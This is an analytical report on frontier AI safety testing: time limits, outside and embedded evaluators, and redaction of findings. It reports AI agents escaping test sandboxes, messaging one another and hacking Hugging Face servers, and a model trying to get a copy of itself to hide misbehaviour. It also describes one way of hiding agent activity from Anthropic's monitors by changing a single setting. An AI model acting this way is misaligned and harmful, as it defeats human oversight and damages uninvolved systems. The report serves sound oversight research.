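*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. METR had 6 days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, 7 days with GPT-4.5, and three weeks with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 over 8 days in April 2026. Short tests are therefore not new, and for many models nobody has disclosed the testing period.

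The clearest sign that outside testers are getting less time comes from Anthropic's models. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 but only three working days with Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later. Three working days is 15% of the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

Apollo Research received a version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and another version two days later. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. A system card can therefore name an outside tester without including an assessment from that tester.

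Evaluators also run short of staff. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate the model directly. According to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), METR lacked the capacity and prioritized a longer assessment of risks at OpenAI.

### What developers report about outside testing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compares their outside testing in each edition of its index. The table shows the comparisons from the November 2025 and July 2026 editions. The July edition uses evidence up to 3 June.

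| Developer | Outside testers, 2025 edition | Outside testers, 2026 edition | Longest access for any tester | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nine (GPT-5) | Seven (GPT-5.5) | Two to three weeks in both editions | Offered to all; some decline |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Three to five weeks, then two to three | Pays for testers' time |
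| Anthropic | AISI and Apollo Research (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | AISI (Claude Opus 4.7) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | None mentioned (Llama 4) | Eight, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio (Muse Spark) | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Unnamed (Grok 4) | None mentioned (Grok 4.1) | More than five weeks, then not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai | A Chinese state institute (GLM-4.6) | None (GLM-5) | Not stated | Not stated |

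Meta went from no known outside testing to testing by eight organisations, while known outside testing declined at xAI and Z.ai. Google DeepMind began naming its testers but gave them less time. Neither edition found any public mention of outside testing at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Testers' depth of access also varied in 2026. OpenAI and Meta gave at least some testers a helpful-only version. Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject but did not report sharing a helpful-only version. All three companies gave testers higher usage limits than the public. OpenAI gave AISI more access than most testers get, including prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. This made weaknesses easier to find.

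OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no financial ties to AISI, METR or the American institute, but did not say this about Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio. The Future of Life Institute's index relies on the companies' own documents and survey answers, which it cannot verify. In 2025, for example, xAI reported the longest access of any company but did not name the testers, so nobody could ask them what they had found.

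### What a clean result can rule out

A test that finds no dangerous behaviour is weaker evidence of safety when evaluators have less time. A hypothetical evaluator who completes 20 long runs a day would have 60 clean runs after three days and 420 after three weeks.

Suppose the model would behave dangerously in a share *p* of all runs. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. As *p* rises, a completely clean result becomes less likely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean result has fallen to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

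*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 runs, the bound is about 4.9%. If the true rate were higher, the evaluator would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing 60 clean runs. With many runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, so making it ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs.

The table adds a case in which five testers share the 20 daily runs equally, and shows each evaluator's chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs.

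| Time with the model | Runs | Upper bound if all runs are clean | Chance of seeing a 1% behaviour at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days, shared by five testers | 12 | 22% | 11% |
| 3 days | 60 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 3 weeks | 420 | 0.7% | 99% |
| 150 days | 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

Even three weeks of testing could miss a serious problem. At a rate of 0.7%, a model would behave dangerously in 7,000 of a million comparable tasks. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about five months, and the developer might have released a newer model by then.

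The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 420 runs were 20 tasks repeated 21 times each, and the model always behaved the same way on a given task, the evaluator would have only 20 independent results and a bound of about 14%. The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble real use, which may be false if the model recognises a test. Finally, it assumes that reviewers notice every dangerous act. If they missed half, the bound after three weeks would double to about 1.4%.

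Short tests are much better at finding common behaviour than rare behaviour. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI's hacking tests that summer recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, an evaluator with 60 runs would have a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one case. Skilled testers can also improve their chances by designing runs to provoke the behaviour they fear. Three days of testing may therefore be enough to find a common fault, but not to show that a rare one is absent.

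### The price of a harder test

More time helps little if the test is too easy. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, Stanford's hacking benchmark, so those challenges can barely measure improvement in the next model. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark.

EquiStamp received a request to build a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, its chief executive, said that doing this responsibly would require buying information about such flaws, known as zero-days. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of writing and running the tests. At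 those prices, the $2,937,000 grant that Open Philanthropy gave Stanford for hacking tests would have bought 29 to 58 zero-days.

A zero-day can also stop being useful as a test at any time, because the software's maker may find and fix it. Reporting the flaw protects the software's users but spoils the test, so an evaluator who wants to keep using it has to leave those users exposed. The model's developer might also learn of the flaw from records of the test. OpenAI offers not to keep testers' data, but this is not technically possible for every new model.

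One frontier company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws. This would be cheaper, but an agent looking for weaknesses in real systems could attack people who never agreed to take part. In the same month, OpenAI's models did this during a test, without OpenAI intending it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In May 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running these models found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another during training. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or messaging between agents in many of the training environments.

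In July, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit software to obtain a hidden answer. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on these tasks shared discoveries on an improvised message board, escaped their isolated test environment and looked for solutions on other companies' systems. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

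The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents running one of the unreleased research models carried out most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Most of the agents already had the correct answers but continued the attack on the false assumption that the grader would also check how they had found those answers. Continuing did not improve their scores.

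OpenAI had several chances to intervene. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but they decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system after an outage, which erased the message board, and then restarted the tests. Within days, the agents built another. OpenAI connected its models to the breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

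Testing only finished models before release could not have prevented this. The model that drove the attack was never going to be released, so it would not have had a pre-release test. It had learned some of the behaviour during training, and the damage occurred during an evaluation inside OpenAI.

Outsiders who tested a finished product would also have been less likely to see the behaviour. OpenAI later found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. If a model did so in 10% of runs without them, it might do so in only 0.1% of runs with them, and a tester would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The agents also influenced one another across separate runs, so even many runs with isolated agents might not have shown what they would do together.

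Testing a finished model did reveal related tendencies. METR (2026) published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before the breach. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI also told METR about incidents that included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

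METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. The next day, OpenAI staff looked into the alert and let the evaluation continue. METR had also warned that future models might learn to evade monitoring, and that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not check for this because checking would require deep access to internal systems.

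Monitoring during the test might have stopped the attack. OpenAI already had a system that checked models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company now requires this monitoring for tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

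Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argued after the breach that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after many of its own teams were using the model. Earlier outside testing could have helped. But OpenAI's own staff saw some of the signs and did not stop the runs, so outside testers would also have needed someone with the authority to act on their warnings.

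### Testing by permission

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short testing periods and limited connections because they need to stay on the companies' "good side". An evaluator can refuse an inadequate offer, but the developer can then release the model without that evaluator's test.

Outside testers may also need the developer's permission to publish their results. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

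Developers can also limit an investigation after something has gone wrong. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face breach. That period included the main attack but not the warnings in May and June or the agents' deeper intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI described the warnings and the later intrusion in its own report.

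Past cooperation does not guarantee access to the next model. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, but Ticong points out that AISI was able to test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American organisations. So the restriction alone does not explain the change. Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after AISI's accident with Mythos 5, though nobody has shown that this was why AISI did not get early access to Mythos 5.1.

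Existing rules reduce this dependence only partly. The EU's code excuses a company from outside testing if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, so a shortage of evaluators could weaken the requirement. California's law, and the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027, require large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by reporting that none were. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

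### When a few groups test many models

The July 2026 index shows gaps between the evaluators' specialities. AISI, the only outside tester it lists for Claude Opus 4.7, tested hacking and alignment, so the index shows no outside test of the model's ability to help with biological weapons. For GPT-5.5, it lists no direct outside test of the ability to automate AI research, one of METR's subjects. Such gaps may let dangers go undetected. This is an inference, but the Hugging Face breach makes it plausible, because the breach combined hacking, cheating and cooperation between agents, and separate tests of each might not have shown how they would work together.

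The index also documents little replication. It found no public mention of independent experts checking a developer's own tests of dangerous abilities for any of the nine companies' flagship models. Outside groups do sometimes test the same ability. AISI, Irregular and the American institute all tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability, but Apollo Research was the only group listed as testing it for scheming. The claim that errors survive because nobody repeats a test is again an inference.

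METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, so a second evaluator could have reached a very different figure. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable, and relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

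Shared blind spots are the least documented of these problems. Apollo Research tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in 2026. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and, Anthropic reports, the rival models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. An evaluator whose method misses a certain kind of deception could miss it in every company's models. Suppose any one method has a 10% chance of missing a danger present in three companies' models. The chance of missing it in all three would be 0.1% if three evaluators used independent methods, but 10% if one evaluator used the same method throughout. None of these sources identifies a case where this happened, though one would be hard to discover if nobody used a different method.

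OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to guard against blind spots. These assessors can notice what a company's own staff have overlooked, but they are less likely to catch mistakes they have in common.

A few expert teams may still do better than many weak ones. A less experienced team might have accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's automatic scores and announced a time horizon of more than 270 hours. Concentrating expensive tests in fewer groups also saves money, since one group can buy a set of zero-days and use it on several companies' models, instead of each group buying its own.

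Adding testers can make each test weaker if the developer does not raise the usage cap. If five teams each got 84 of the 420 runs in the invented example, a clean result would give each team an upper bound of about 3.5% instead of 0.7%. They could get back to 0.7% by pooling their results, but only if their tests were comparable. More teams would also mean more places where a model without safeguards could escape or someone could steal it. AISI's accident shows that even a well-funded evaluator can make containment mistakes.

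But even a strong team has limited time and can leave an important model untested. METR, for example, decided not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly. If only one team tests for each danger, there is also nobody to challenge its judgment when a result depends on how it treats cheating by the model. A second strong team that could repeat the most important tests would probably add more than several weak ones, provided the developer gave both strong teams enough time.

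## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, records and staff. METR first tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get around the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes one weakness METR found. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, and changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity, which hid it from the monitors. An outsider without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably have missed this.

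That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). He also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, regardless of what its competitors did. Outsiders cannot see a company's training runs, so without embedded evaluators they cannot tell whether it has slowed down. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*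 (2026) describes embedded evaluators as the first step in the plan to control the pace of development.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea in general terms.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on the subject six days later. Besides the conditions on independence, the signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, unfiltered contact with its board, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

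OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this plausible but noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge of 12 September.

### How the two schemes compare

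Anthropic's scheme includes the partnership with Accenture and access for six METR staff. The fullest evidence of what Anthropic allows in practice is METR's assessment of its research, published in November. But METR began that work on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, so the assessment is weaker evidence of what the pledge changed.

OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a different subject. Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

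Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will analyse the internal activity of OpenAI's models, which outside evaluators have rarely been able to do with closed models. However, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

| | METR's assessment at Anthropic | OpenAI's agreements |
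|---|---|---|
| People | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff | Six from Apollo, plus teams from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Duration | 11 weeks | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Varies by project; includes selected unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and staff |
| Choice of questions | METR controlled its methods and conclusions; Anthropic could decline requests for information | Each evaluator has an agreed subject; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
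| Payment | None, but free tokens | METR takes no money from AI companies; Apollo generally charges the market rate |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | In Apollo's project, OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to publish | METR could publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence | Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how redactions affect them |

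OpenAI's scheme involves more organisations and lets some of them test models directly. Anthropic gave METR a broader view of the company's research, including its computing power, staffing and forecasts for a future model. Neither arrangement clearly gives evaluators the same access as a senior employee, who could usually consult records and try models without negotiating in advance.

### The four claims that Apollo is testing

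Apollo wants to know whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned with their developers' intentions and under control. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion find no tendency towards it.
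- Models never attempted subversion while the company was using them internally.
- Monitors would detect reasoning that led to subversion.

Apollo published these claims six weeks before OpenAI announced the project, which suggests that OpenAI did not choose the questions to suit itself.

The claims depend on one another. A clean record of internal use is reassuring only if subversive reasoning would have shown up in it. Good evaluation results are less convincing if the model recognised that it was being tested, but training records might show whether it had learned to please its graders.

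Apollo will begin with the claim about training. It will have access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, OpenAI's own test results, and records of what the company changed during training. It will turn to the remaining claims in the second stage.

Limits on access matter most for the third claim, because a single attempt would disprove it, but proving it would require searching all internal use. Suppose a model had attempted subversion in ten different sessions. If Apollo could read a random 1% of sessions, it would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one attempt. With 20% of sessions, the chance would be about 89%. If OpenAI chose the sessions, nobody could calculate the chance, because OpenAI might have left out the relevant ones by accident or on purpose.

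Apollo has said its access was limited in scope from the start. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at an organisation called Nightingale thought these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. However, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it publicly explain the conditions of its work and list the questions it could not assess, so readers should be able to tell a search that found no problems from one that was incomplete.

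### How METR measured progress at Anthropic

METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. This matters to everyone who tests models, because faster research leaves less time between generations. An internal model may also help build its successor before the public knows it exists.

From August to October 2026, METR reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staffing figures and employee surveys. It also knew when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. METR could therefore measure progress inside the company, which public releases sometimes lag behind, and include models that were never released.

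The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models METR included and what it assumed about the difficulty of the tasks. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those choices fitted the data about equally well.

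The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or competitors may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. METR did not determine which explanation was right.

After weighing the index alongside other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether a model has succeeded.

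### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, with a rough guess of 80%. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the other factors alone would have raised the rate to only about 1.2 times its old level.

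That figure is a judgment, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate was accurate, it would not mean that the company's research was moving 12 times faster. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program and two to run. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster but does not change the running time, the experiment takes about 2.2 days instead of 4, which is about 1.8 times faster.

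*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot see which ones METR considered or why it dismissed them.

### What readers can conclude after the redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by summarizing its redactions. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

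This reason is plausible because a detailed account of how one company doubled its rate of progress would be valuable to its competitors, and anyone worried about the pace of AI development would have a reason to keep it from them. But the same evidence would help outsiders judge whether Anthropic should slow down. Sam McCandlish, who is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

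The public evidence still makes it fairly likely that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has accelerated, since all the estimates that METR reported from the index were above 1. The evidence is much weaker on the size of the increase, since estimates of 1.1 and 2.9 would have very different consequences. Readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment about AI's share of the increase and the lack of bottlenecks.

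That judgment deserves some weight because METR took no payment and controlled its own conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not just confirming what it already believed. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence was stronger than the published evidence.

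Publishing all the hidden evidence might have made the debate better informed without settling it. METR warned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together.

METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore be more cautious about conclusions that depend on redacted measurements than about those supported by public data. But only a second evaluator with the same access, or someone with the power to demand the evidence, could check whether METR misread a redacted measurement. Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would not require the company's permission.

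### The disagreement over Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. By then, Claude was writing most of the code that went into the company's products and systems.

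Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR was able to read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

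Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5. An evaluator who saw only the public statement could not have known how close to two the company thought the figure was.

(The factor of two in the risk report is not the same measurement as METR's main estimate. Anthropic was estimating how much AI speeds up its research, while METR compared the rate at which models were improving with the rate in an earlier period, whatever the cause.)

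The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for AI that accelerates AI research. METR disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold but did not dispute that the risk of catastrophe was low. Ajeya Cotra, whose METR colleagues had carried out the assessment, went further in a separate post. Cotra concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

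METR had been more critical of Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it reviewed the same section of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). That section argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were not detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

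METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. Anthropic was still expected to revise the report in response, and METR published a second review covering the planned changes.

### The case for embedding evaluators

Supporters argue that outsiders cannot see some dangers. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. An outsider with access only to the finished model cannot check how the company used earlier versions or responded to warnings.

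Bad tendencies can also appear during training and then become hard to see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites research finding that, during one stage of training, OpenAI's o3 went from writing that it might be under test in 2% of cases to doing so in over 20%. If a model later stopped writing such thoughts, an evaluator with access to only the final checkpoint might see no sign of them.

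A company's own tests may also miss serious problems. Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking model of its own that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. This is a good argument for projects like Transluce's, which examines the quality of a developer's evaluations instead of adding another test of the final model.

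Working on site may also be safer for the company. Remote evaluators need login details and connections that an attacker could exploit, whereas visitors can use the company's computers in a secure room. European Central Bank inspectors already work this way, with read-only access to a bank's systems and a lockable office. Evaluators who already know a company's systems could also investigate incidents faster.

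The paper acknowledges several drawbacks. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work. What they write down could also end up in court. The American bank Capital One, for example, had to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. While the schemes remain voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on risks that more secretive competitors avoid.

The researchers think companies can manage most of these problems. They recommend measures including continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a reason whenever a company refuses an evaluator's request. A senior employee would be responsible for responding to the findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. Both companies' current arrangements are more limited. The projects at OpenAI with published lengths last from six weeks to four months,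 and although Amodei has promised an ongoing arrangement, METR's assessment ended after 11 weeks.

### The critics' objections

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements, especially since the company signed them voluntarily, but argued that they did not fulfil Altman's promise. An employee doing similar research could follow a suspicion from one training run to another, while METR must stay within a selected run in the first phase of its project. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

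OpenAI can reply that this is only a first phase. It makes sense to test the legal and security arrangements on a small scale before giving outsiders full access, and Mowshowitz hoped the company would use the pilot for this. The reply will be more convincing if OpenAI widens the evaluators' access after the pilot. If it keeps the same restrictions in 2027, the critics will have been right that it retreated from the pledge.

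A second objection, reflected in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), is that even excellent access may produce little that anyone else can use. METR, for example, had more access than it expected for its assessment but could not publish most of its best evidence. By contrast, a small public benchmark may reveal less about a company, but anyone can check the result.

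OpenAI's rules on interviews create a similar difficulty. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that staff had ignored a warning during training, but no record of the warning existed and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could not report it. It could only say that OpenAI had refused and explain how this limited its conclusions.

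The rule does protect OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, which an evaluator should not present as facts. But candid conversations are one of the main reasons to work inside a company, because employees know about undocumented practices and may have concerns they have not raised with management. The AI Evaluator Forum's proposal would give companies less control, because it would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.

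Supporters can fairly respond that an evaluation can be useful even if its findings stay private. Anthropic could fix the weakness in its monitoring whether or not METR published the details, and a board could act on a confidential warning. This helps to reduce risk but does less for public accountability, because outsiders may never find out if the company ignores a private warning.

Unlike bank examiners and nuclear inspectors, who usually have a legal right to enter, embedded evaluators work at a company only by invitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a hesitant developer to take part, but it would also let the developer stop the evaluations that mattered most.

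Apollo Research, which supports embedding and will take part in it, accepts that the schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Evaluators can report what they recommended, but outsiders will find it hard to check how much weight a company gave the findings, because it may have several reasons for delaying a model or changing its training and need not disclose them.

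### Who gets inside

No university is named in either scheme, but academics have helped to shape the idea of embedded evaluation. Researchers at Harvard and Stanford co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, and professors at Princeton, Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and Toronto signed the Forum's letter. The signatories also asked companies to create broader forms of access for independent researchers, and said that embedded evaluation should not replace such access.

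The terms would be a poor fit for most university groups. A researcher might spend months on site and then be unable to publish the most important evidence, which would make it hard to get the work into a journal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also suggests a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor of the company they assessed. Some American bank examiners already face a one-year restriction on working for banks they have supervised. A similar rule for AI could deter doctoral students, many of whom hope to work in the industry. For now, academics are more likely to work inside the companies by joining an organisation such as METR.

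Most of the evaluators were established before the pledges, including Apollo, Transluce and METR, which works with both companies. The schemes give these groups deeper access but take up much of their limited staff. Apollo's six people would be 30% to 40% of the 15 to 20 employees it had in January 2026, and the six METR staff with access to Anthropic are almost a quarter of METR's technical staff. Unless both organisations hire, they will have fewer people for research and pre-release tests.

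Accenture and Goodfire are the clearest additions to the pool of outside evaluators, but both have ties that make their independence harder to judge. Accenture sells services built on Claude. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
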